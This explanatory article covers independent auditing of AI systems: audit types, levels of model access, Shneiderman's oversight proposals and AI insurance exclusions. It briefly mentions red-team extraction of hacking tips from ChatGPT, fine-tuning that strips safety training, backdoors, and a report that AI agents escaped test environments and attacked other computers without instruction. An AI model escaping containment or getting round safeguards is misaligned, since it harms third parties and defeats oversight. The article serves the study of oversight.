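# Independent oversight of AI systems and why outside auditors struggle to check them

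## What independent oversight of AI is and who does it

Independent oversight of AI is the checking of an AI system by people who do not answer to the company that builds or runs it, and who have some way to get their findings acted on. Civil servants, university researchers, charities, accounting firms, reporters and judges all do it. They may examine a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot that millions of people consult, or how a company decides that a new model is safe to release. Such checks are routine in many other industries, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply.

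### Audits, evaluations and other checks

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) noted that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as if they meant the same thing. To see how they differ, suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores each job application from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores.

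An evaluation is a test of what the software does. A tester might run last year's applications through it and find that 30 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women score high enough for an interview. An audit compares results like these with a stated claim or standard and ends in a judgement. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the four-fifths rule as an example of a precise standard for hiring tools. Under this American rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is only 70 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails.

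A certification is a formal statement that a product meets a fixed list of requirements, which buyers can rely on without repeating the checks. An investigation traces a harm back to its causes. If a rejected job applicant complains, for example, someone has to reconstruct which version of the software scored her, what information it used, and what the recruiter did with the score. Oversight includes all of these, plus whatever obliges the company to respond.

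Auditors also sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organization inspects its own work. In a second-party check, a customer inspects its supplier, and in a third-party check, the inspector works for neither. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an AI example of each: a company's own AI ethics team, a public agency that tests a product for bias as part of buying it, and the US Food and Drug Administration when it examines a medical AI tool before sale.

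Researchers differ on whether hired consultants count as third-party auditors. Raji and colleagues list as third-party work a study of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under EU law, classes contractors who work with the developer, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second parties. The stricter definition is safer because a consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. Under that definition, a third-party auditor is not the developer, its customer, or a contractor acting on its behalf.

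### Why the model is only part of the system

The hiring software contains a model, the trained component that turns an application into a score. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US Commerce Department agency, also defines a model as one component of an AI system. The deployed system that the supermarket's recruiters use includes several others. The vendor has added written instructions to favour experience in shops. A filter removes names and photographs, and a lookup tool checks past employers against a database. The interface shows twenty applicants per page, and a busy recruiter may never open the second page. The chain's managers choose the cut-off score, and in March the vendor replaces the model with a newer one. Any of these can change who gets an interview, so a test that finds no problem with the model alone in January doesn't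 show whether the deployed system treats applicants fairly in April.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) found this gap when they studied five audits by forensic laboratories of software that interprets DNA samples. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by its probability if the suspect did not. An analyst must first enter an estimate of how many people's DNA the sample contains, and that estimate significantly affects the ratio. The standard for these audits envisages tests of the whole system, including the people who use it, but the laboratories mostly measured the software.

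Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or the software around it and users change their habits.

### The chain from mandate to consequence

To protect anyone, an outside check needs six things in sequence: a mandate to look, access to the system, competent tests, an independent judgement on the results, a report that reaches people who can act on it, and a consequence for the company if the findings are bad. Goodman describes a shorter sequence, in which information is used for evaluation and evaluation leads to consequences such as legal liability. Raji and colleagues identify similar elements in a survey of audits in finance, health care, transport and environmental protection.

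Each step has failed somewhere or could easily fail. New York City requires audits of AI hiring tools, but Jin and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the wording gives companies wide discretion over whether the law covers their software. If the supermarket chain decides that its software isn't covered, no audit begins.

Auditors can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some internal values, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. When NTIA asked the public about AI accountability, respondents named lack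 of access to system components as one of the chief barriers, according to the agency's *Requisites for AI Accountability*. Companies can also withdraw access. Facebook, for example, disabled accounts involved in a New York University team's study of political targeting, as an auditor recalls in The Stanford Daily's *UC Berkeley Ph.D. student proposes third-party auditor system to improve AI*.

Even with full access, testers can miss problems if they measure the wrong thing. The US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested face-recognition products for years without comparing results across demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Even when the testing is good, an auditor who wants next year's contract may find reasons to treat a failing ratio of 0.79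 as a pass. Reports may also go unpublished. The law firm Luminos.Law markets much of its AI work as "privileged and confidential", and Birhane and colleagues found little evidence of its effects.

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed audits by governments, journalists, law firms, consultancies and campaigners. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, though they add that the effects of academic work often appear years later.

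Each step depends on the result of the one before it, so strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. If six steps each succeeded 90 per cent of the time and failed independently, all six would succeed only about 53 per cent of the time. Publicity can sometimes substitute for legal power. Gender Shades, an audit of face-analysis products by outsiders whom nobody had appointed, led to improvements in products on the market after its results were published. The audit still needed access, sound tests and an audience.

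### Who checks AI at the end of 2026

The bodies that check AI differ most in what they can compel.

| Overseer | Can demand | Cannot demand |
|---|---|---|
| British and American government testing institutes | Whatever a company has agreed to provide | Access that a company refuses, or a halt to a release |
| Regulators | Records, explanations and fines, where a statute covers the matter | Anything outside their statute |
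| Non-profit evaluators | What their agreement with the developer grants | Further access, or changes to the product |
| Accounting and consulting firms | What the client's contract grants | Answers to questions the client has ruled out |
| Academics | What any user can get, plus some platform data under EU law | Most internal records |
| Journalists | Public records from government agencies | A company's private documents |
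| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case, and obedience to their orders | Anything before somebody brings a case |

Government institutes have the most technical capacity of these but, in Britain and the United States, little legal power. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its attack team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).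 The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The American institute is part of NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also relies on voluntary agreements. Under deals announced in May, it tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Few private auditors could do this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes the same point about national-security tests in general, which require very sensitive knowledge.

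A presidential order in June then invited companies to give security agencies early access to their models, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking skills. Rozen (2026) could not learn which measures the government would use or how it would report results (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not see how results would be reported. CAISSI's independence from politics is also in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) disclosed that officials had asked its staff to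 report informally to a White House office.

Regulators examine a narrower range of issues but have more power to act on them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for misusing children's data, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites as an example of an audit that led to a real penalty. The non-profit METR has reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture sell audits.

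Journalists and courts usually get involved after an AI system is released. A Financial Times investigation led Microsoft to discontinue a collection of celebrity faces. Birhane and colleagues report that Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped to overturn the algorithm that graded A-level exams and to halt another that sorted visa applications.

### The case for outside checks, and the sceptic's case

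The argument for outside checks starts from a conflict of interest. A developer gains by releasing a product early but also decides how much safety testing is enough. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off too soon. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning, because regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. A European think tank, interface, likens internal assessment to writing and grading your own test, and asks why general-purpose AI should escape outside assessment when syringes and boilers do not. There is some evidence that outsiders find safety problems. Tests by the British and American institutes before release found some, which the developers then fixed.

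Publishing more would not be enough, because much of the evidence has to stay confidential. Explaining exactly how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would help people make one, and publishing details of security against theft would help thieves. Someone outside the company therefore has to review this material in confidence and report their conclusions publicly, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The companies accept this up to a point. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), endorses third-party assessment "where appropriate", a condition that is open to interpretation.

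Sceptics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. People may be careful with a product they know nobody has checked, but the word "audited" can make them less careful even when the product is still faulty. Researchers call this audit-washing. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised 100 per cent accuracy across all demographic groups, citing an American Civil Liberties Union test method. Raji and colleagues point out that this claim had no bearing on whether Clearview had gathered its photographs legally, which was the subject of legal action in several jurisdictions.

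According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, no standard exists for a rigorous audit of the most powerful models. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, argues that without standards or a clear view of how audits are done, an outsider can hardly verify a claim that a product has passed one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

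A loosely worded standard does not ensure rigorous audits. All five DNA-software audits that Jin and colleagues examined could pass as compliant with the official American standard. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. It also provides for limits on the software's use wherever tests show failures, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. Their reports also left out details that an outsider would need to verify the results. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a court counted a DNA program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

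Five reports from one area of forensic science cannot show how common the problem is, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether the software gave wrong answers. They do describe two cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded results for samples outside the range where the laboratories' own tests had found that the software performed acceptably. The best reply to sceptics is that by stating where a system stops being reliable, an audit gives a judge, a regulator or a buyer grounds to refuse it. Bogen similarly advises auditors to disclose their methods and the version they examined, and to set the threshold for concern before running the test.

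## Shneiderman's proposals for human-centred accountability

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2016 that algorithms need independent oversight of the kind governments already apply to buildings, banks and aircraft. He made his name in user interface design, with work on the hyperlink and the touch-screen keyboard. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* noted in 2017 that he was not an expert in machine learning. That matters less than it might because his proposals mostly concern which institutions should review a system and what records and powers the reviewers need.

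### People are responsible for what software does

Shneiderman believes an algorithm cannot be responsible for anything. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), he said that computers are "no more intelligent than a wooden pencil" and that whoever uses a pencil is responsible for what they do with it. Software usually involves several parties: its developers, the company that sold it and its operators. If a supermarket chain's hiring software turns away a well-qualified applicant, the explanation "the algorithm rejected her" leaves all of them out.

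Shneiderman said that most software contracts also protect developers from liability for failures, either through "hold harmless" terms or by supplying the product "as is". He wants these terms removed. Lawyers have told him that existing liability law would probably be good enough without them.

This still leaves open which of the people involved should be liable. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues cite medicine, where a doctrine of "competent human intervention" has shifted liability from device makers to the professionals who use the devices. A recruiter who clicks "reject" beside 300 low scores a day could become liable in the same way. Holding her responsible is fair only if she could understand the scores and overrule them.

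### Automation and human control can rise together

Designers have often assumed that more automation must mean less human control. Sheridan and Verplank's widely used 1978 scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman once made the same assumption in his textbook. According to the slides for his London lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), the first edition in 1986 was about "balancing" automation and human control, while the sixth, thirty years later, was about ensuring human control as automation increases.

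In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman put automation and human control on separate axes. A piano has little automation and leaves all control to the player, while an airbag is highly automated and gives the driver none because there would be no time to act. A surgical robot is high on both, since the surgeon stays in control and the machine makes the incisions more precise.

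The two axes help to show whose conduct an investigator should examine. Nobody can veto an airbag as it inflates, so the investigator should question those who designed, tested and monitored it. An operator who has the time, information and means to step in shares the responsibility. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked the information and the means. Its automatic control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. The designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the pilots were not trained to override it. Shneiderman calls this excessive automation. He argues that excessive human control is also dangerous, and recommends devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car.

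*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the separation of the two axes as Shneiderman's key insight. But a person with a veto may not be able to use it well. Shneiderman cites critics who point out that people must work harder to monitor an autonomous system because they are unsure what it will do, and that they often perform worse as a result. Outside auditors of the supermarket would therefore have to count how often recruiters overrule a score and how often they are right to do so.

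### Oversight before, during and after use

In November 2016 Shneiderman published an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that called for three forms of independent oversight of algorithms. His London slides pair each form with public bodies that already do similar work.

Planning oversight takes place before a system is used, and is modelled on zoning boards, planning commissions and environmental impact statements. A zoning board reviews the plans for a house before anyone builds it, and an inspector later certifies that people may live there. Under a similar rule, the vendor of the hiring software would have to show a board how the product treats men and women before a supermarket could use it.

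Continuous monitoring would follow the example of the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks while they do business. This would address a weakness of one-off audits, which can go out of date within weeks. When the vendor replaced its model in March, the overseer would see whether interview rates changed in April.

Shneiderman's model for retrospective analysis of disasters is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane, train and boat accidents and publishes its findings with recommendations.

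The slides then raise the questions of how independent an overseer is, whether it can use subpoenas to compel testimony or obtain documents, and whether it can enforce its recommendations. The overseers they list differ widely on all three, and include companies' own audit committees, the external audits that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires, and federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On Science Friday, Shneiderman praised the independence of the NTSB, which Congress placed outside all other agencies and funds separately because it often investigates their work. He wanted investigators of algorithms to have enough "teeth", possibly including subpoena power, and to publish their reports. He left open whether anyone would have to obey their recommendations. A body modelled on the NTSB would have good access and strong independence, but because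 the NTSB is not a regulator, someone else would have to impose any consequences.

### The National Algorithms Safety Board

Shneiderman calls the new body the National Algorithms Safety Board. Quartz reported that, under the London proposal, the board would review high-stakes algorithms, disclose how they work, investigate their failures and tell the public what went wrong.

He has since considered other designs. According to GeekWire, he said at a 2019 workshop in Seattle that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of specialists who join other agencies' investigations in health care, road safety, finance and consumer protection. In a later essay in The Hill, which Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarizes, he asks whether existing agencies such as the FDA and the SEC could do the job.

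A visiting team has an advantage over a single national board because its host agency already understands the field, such as hospitals or stock markets. But a team can only work where some agency has jurisdiction. Participants at the same workshop discussed disinformation made with AI. A 1996 law known as Section 230 absolves online platforms of responsibility for the content they transmit, which is an obstacle to placing a team at the Federal Communications Commission, though that agency may seem the natural host. Shneiderman suggested changing or reinterpreting the law.

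Others oppose a new body altogether. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New and Castro (2018) argued that proposals such as an independent commission to regulate algorithms would reduce the use of AI. This objection is strongest against planning oversight, which could delay or block a product. Shneiderman accepts that people usually see planning oversight as regulation, and says that investigation alone would be valuable. A board that only investigated failures could not delay a launch, although companies would have to pay to keep records for it.

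### Fifteen recommendations

In October 2020 Shneiderman widened the plan to cover what companies should do themselves. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* lists 15 recommendations at three levels.

| Team: reliable systems | Organization: safety culture | Industry: independent oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | 11. Government interventions and regulation |
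| 2. Software engineering workflows | 7. Hiring and training oriented to safety | 12. Accounting firms conduct external audits |
| 3. Verification and validation testing | 8. Extensive reporting of failures and near misses | 13. Insurance companies compensate for AI failures |
| 4. Bias testing to enhance fairness | 9. Internal review boards for problems and future plans | 14. Non-governmental and civil society organizations |
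| 5. Explainable user interfaces | 10. Alignment with industry standard practices | 15. Professional organizations and research institutes |

Only the industry column covers independent oversight, but outsiders depend on the other two. For instance, an investigator can't reconstruct a failure that nobody recorded. Shneiderman therefore wants "a flight data recorder for every robot", and by 2019 he was asking for one for every algorithm as well. In the hiring software, a recorder would keep the details of each decision that an investigator needs when a rejected applicant complains. He points out that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage after high-speed trading programs cause a sudden crash.

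In 2017 Shneiderman said that no standard existed for how an algorithm should log its use, and that analysts lacked tools for finding patterns in logs of a million or a billion lines. Robot researchers have since built and tested several recorders and then drafted an open standard, as Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes. Falco and colleagues expect what is logged to differ by industry. A medical device would log sensor readings and every keypress with its time. Trading firms already record each trade but may also need to record how the machine contributed to the decision.

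Recommendation 8 extends the record to near misses, which are mistakes or dangerous practices that caused no serious harm. Suppose a recruiter notices that the software has given every applicant from one college a score of zero, and corrects it before any rejections go out. Another supermarket with the same software may not notice the error. Shneiderman's models are NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the FDA's system for reporting adverse events, and Bugzilla, which tracks software faults. Inside the company, a review board would discuss the reports at regular meetings, as hospital boards do.

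Falco and colleagues want to require companies to publish anonymous data on failures so that independent researchers can study them. This would go further than aviation, where individual incident reports are voluntary and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data.

Ending hold-harmless contracts, as Shneiderman wants, would make such openness harder. A developer who can be sued has a reason to hide a near miss, because reporting it might help a future claimant. Falco and colleagues suggest a scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which victims would receive money without proving fault and companies could document their mistakes with less fear of a lawsuit. The scheme might also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, unless companies with more failures had to pay more into it.

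### Who would do the outside checking

Shneiderman's first candidate for oversight at the industry level is government. He argues that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as he says it did for car safety and fuel efficiency, although many politicians and AI executives fear that it would limit innovation.

Shneiderman's second proposal is that large accounting firms, which already certify companies' financial statements, could develop similar reviews for AI projects. These firms often have close relationships with their clients' internal audit committees. Shneiderman counts this as a strength because it makes clients more likely to carry out the auditor's recommendations, but critics see a conflict of interest. A trusted adviser may well get more faults fixed, but the public most needs to hear about the faults a client refuses to fix, and reporting those puts the relationship at risk.

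Recommendation 12 asks for external audits but doesn't say how much the auditors must see. This matters because laws may use "audit" for either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous, independent review with access to the data, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out.

Shneiderman's example of a campaign group is the Algorithmic Justice League, which pressed large technology companies over bias in face recognition. Such groups can act without a company's invitation, but they depend on companies caring about bad publicity.

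Professional bodies, such as the engineers' association IEEE, write standards that auditors could apply. Shneiderman agrees with sceptics that industry experts and leaders often dominate these bodies and may push for weaker rules. He also says that the budgets, systems and data of leading companies are often far larger than those of academic research centres. In response, he proposes bringing in a wider range of people and reporting incidents openly. These steps would make industry influence easier to notice, but they would not give a university the computers or data to check a company's results. He also hoped that industry-supported research centres could contribute to better governance, and one he named was OpenAI, which is now among the developers that outsiders are trying to check.

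### Independent audits on the financial model

In 2021 Shneiderman was the second of 20 authors on the paper by Falco and colleagues, which combined several of these ideas into one procedure. The group included NASA engineers, a former NTSB chairman and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. They thought existing ethical principles for AI were worthy but of little practical help, and proposed audits with three parts.

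1. **Risk assessment.** Before a system goes into use, the developer lists what could go wrong, how likely and how severe each harm is, and what it has done about it. The list must cover everyone the system might affect. If the system goes on learning, the developer has to revisit assumptions that may have become wrong.
2. **Audit trail.** The system records its actions and their context, so that investigators can explain failures and assign responsibility.
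3. **Adherence.** The system must meet the rules of each place and industry where it operates. A robot in an assisted-living home, for example, might fall under a city's privacy rules as well as health-care regulations.

Auditors would apply rules with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant, such as the four-fifths rule for hiring software. Rules this precise would prevent the evasion found in the DNA-software audits, but they are much harder to write for systems that can meet an enormous range of situations. Because it is often unclear what situations an automated system may face, the proposals include stress tests for such cases.

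They propose a national oversight board for each industry to handle disputes over compliance, with local branches where needed. They accept that many boards would cost more than a single regulator but expect the smaller boards to be more agile.

They model all this on financial auditing. When common American accounting principles came into force in 1973, they write, the SEC made public companies adopt them in less than 18 months, and people now trust independent auditors' reports except in cases of malfeasance and fraud such as Enron. That is a large exception, because outside audits are supposed to deter fraud. The authors recognize that an auditor may favour the paying client over the public. They suggest licensing AI auditors and punishing misconduct with fines or loss of the licence, so that an auditor would lose more by falsifying a result than a client could offer.

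### Most of the measures are voluntary

The financial model had a legal mandate. Falco and colleagues want regulators and courts to enforce AI audits eventually, but they prefer incentives, such as tax benefits for companies that commission audits, while regulators are still learning about the risks. Most of Shneiderman's 15 recommendations also rely on teams, companies and professional bodies choosing to follow them.

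Critics told Shneiderman that such practices were impractical for software teams working at speed. He replied that companies now release partially tested software, and that careful work takes more effort at first but saves money by reducing failures and injuries. This argument is persuasive when the company pays for the failure, but weaker for the supermarket's hiring software, where the rejected applicant suffers most of the harm and may never learn of the error.

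Other sceptics expect short-term budgets and competition to make any commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman replies that companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and submit to independent oversight, though he accepts that they may take years to commit seriously. The organization-level measures therefore need the industry-level ones to keep them in place, and those are largely voluntary too. At the 2019 workshop, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi called the technology industry's focus on ethics "almost a ruse" to avoid talk of regulation.

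One response to Shneiderman in Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* suggests a modest legal duty for companies that assess the impact of their AI systems to publish reports, so that outsiders can judge the systems for themselves. The reports would resemble the detailed annual ones that Congress required from the police when it first authorized electronic surveillance in criminal investigations. Overseers still found those reports useful fifty years later.

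### Insurers as enforcers

Insurance is the most promising way to put pressure on companies without a new law. Insurers have long required builders to follow building codes, and Shneiderman expected them to set conditions for AI too. Falco and colleagues proposed that insurers refuse to cover any automated system that lacks a risk assessment and continuous logs. Most companies rely on insurance, so audits would spread. Insurers could also charge less for a good record. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021) gives the example of lower premiums for self-driving cars with documented safety.

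In 2026 many American insurers were instead moving towards refusing to cover AI at all. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, would exclude the damage if a hardware shop's chatbot gave a customer bad advice about wiring and her house burned down. It would also exclude "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. CG 40 48 excludes only that category, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that actual use might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

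By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. In theory, losing cover could make a company more careful, since it would have to pay for its own accidents, but only if it knows it has lost cover. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that many companies have lost cover for AI without noticing. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. Lucas also found that most clients had not checked their policies.

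Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers were silent on it, which could lead to disputes when companies claim. Policy wording is even harder to write for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' computers without instruction, and it is unclear whether existing policies would pay for such losses. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions and says that there have been very few claims so far. A broker has an interest in keeping cover available, but one of Doyle's colleagues makes the sound practical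 point that when AI is one of several causes of a loss, nobody may be able to separate its contribution.

Falco and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They imagined a self-driving car that crashes after a local garage repairs a flat tyre and disturbs the sensors. To decide who should pay, an insurer needs a record of everyone who worked on the car. The plan depends on insurers to demand audit trails, but insurers need those trails before they can price the risk.

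Some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. This could break the circle, because an insurer that has agreed to pay for AI failures has a reason to ask how a system works and what it records. It would still need a standard to hold the customer to. Building insurers can use a building code, but when Falco and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had developed an equivalent for highly automated systems.

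## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Shneiderman left open how much of a system outside auditors need to see. That depends on what they are trying to find out. Anyone who can submit enough applications to the supermarket's hiring software can work out whether it favours men. It is much harder to find out whether the vendor has returned false results to make the software look fair, and the auditor may need to see the calculations inside the model.

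### What each level of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access submits invented applications and reads the scores. She can send the same application twice, once listing a men's rugby club and once a women's, and compare the results. She can also look for inputs that make the software fail. If she finds none, the software may still have faults, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the applications people might send.

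Companies can make black-box access more useful without revealing anything inside the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways, such as showing the auditor a chatbot's written reasoning, switching off its filters, or supplying a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. If a chatbot gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, the auditor can then tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer.

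Grey-box access often means access to word probabilities. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only outputs would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one who also sees the probabilities can ask once and read that the answer's probability is 0.001.

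With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures more systematically. She can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to look for inputs that cause a failure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box methods. Researchers developed the attacks on openly available models and found that they also worked on the closed ones.

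Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she only tested its replies, she could only collect examples of good behaviour. But if she trains a classifier on the activations and it cannot distinguish users who claimed to be conservative from those who claimed to be liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. This is not proof, because the classifier may be too weak to detect the difference.

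An auditor who can fine-tune the model, or train it further on her own examples, can look for abilities the developer has suppressed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to find out what someone who stole the model could do with it.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests. These help an auditor trace a fault to its cause. If the hiring model learned from the past decisions of managers who hired few women, tests of the model would show only that women score lower, but the training data would show why. The auditor can see from internal test results which problems the company has already looked for, and concentrate on others. If she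 wants to fine-tune the model, having the developer's code can save her weeks of work.

However, documents cannot show how the finished product behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. Black-box access also works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They add that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the company returns honest answers.

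### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been limited to black-box access.

They object that a company familiar with the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The hiring software could learn to score the two rugby players equally and still mark applicants down for career breaks, which women take more often. Asking a language model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached those decisions.

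Another concern is that if black-box audits become the custom, regulators may write them into the rules. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

The argument was stronger on the potential of white-box methods than on their results to date. The authors acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to analyse the workings of a large model thoroughly, and some of their best evidence on attacks came from image recognition. Three of them worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would benefit from deeper access. The paper's more modest conclusion, that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, is hard to dispute, because readers cannot judge the result without knowing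 it.

### Information and time

Access to a model is of little use to an auditor who has only two days to examine it. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three levels that combine access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Might suit |
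|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, with the option of removing safeguards | The model's standing instructions, dangerous topics in its training data, design of its safeguards | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, filter responses and fine-tuning | Also tool settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 | A significant jump in capability |
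| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | A release decision that depends on the results |

Outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide the middle level, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. OpenAI has offered both fine-tuning and word probabilities in the past. At the start of 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they had only public information.

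Access labels vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box techniques. The auditors in two "grey-box audits" may therefore have had quite different powers, which is another reason to list what they could do.

Charnock and colleagues allow for some trade-offs. A company in a hurry could partly make up for a short test by providing word probabilities, because the auditor would then need fewer samples. But they doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, an auditor with all the training data but no white-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

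### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different amounts of access to the model, data (the number of queries) and computing capacity. They measured how far more of one resource can make up for less of another.

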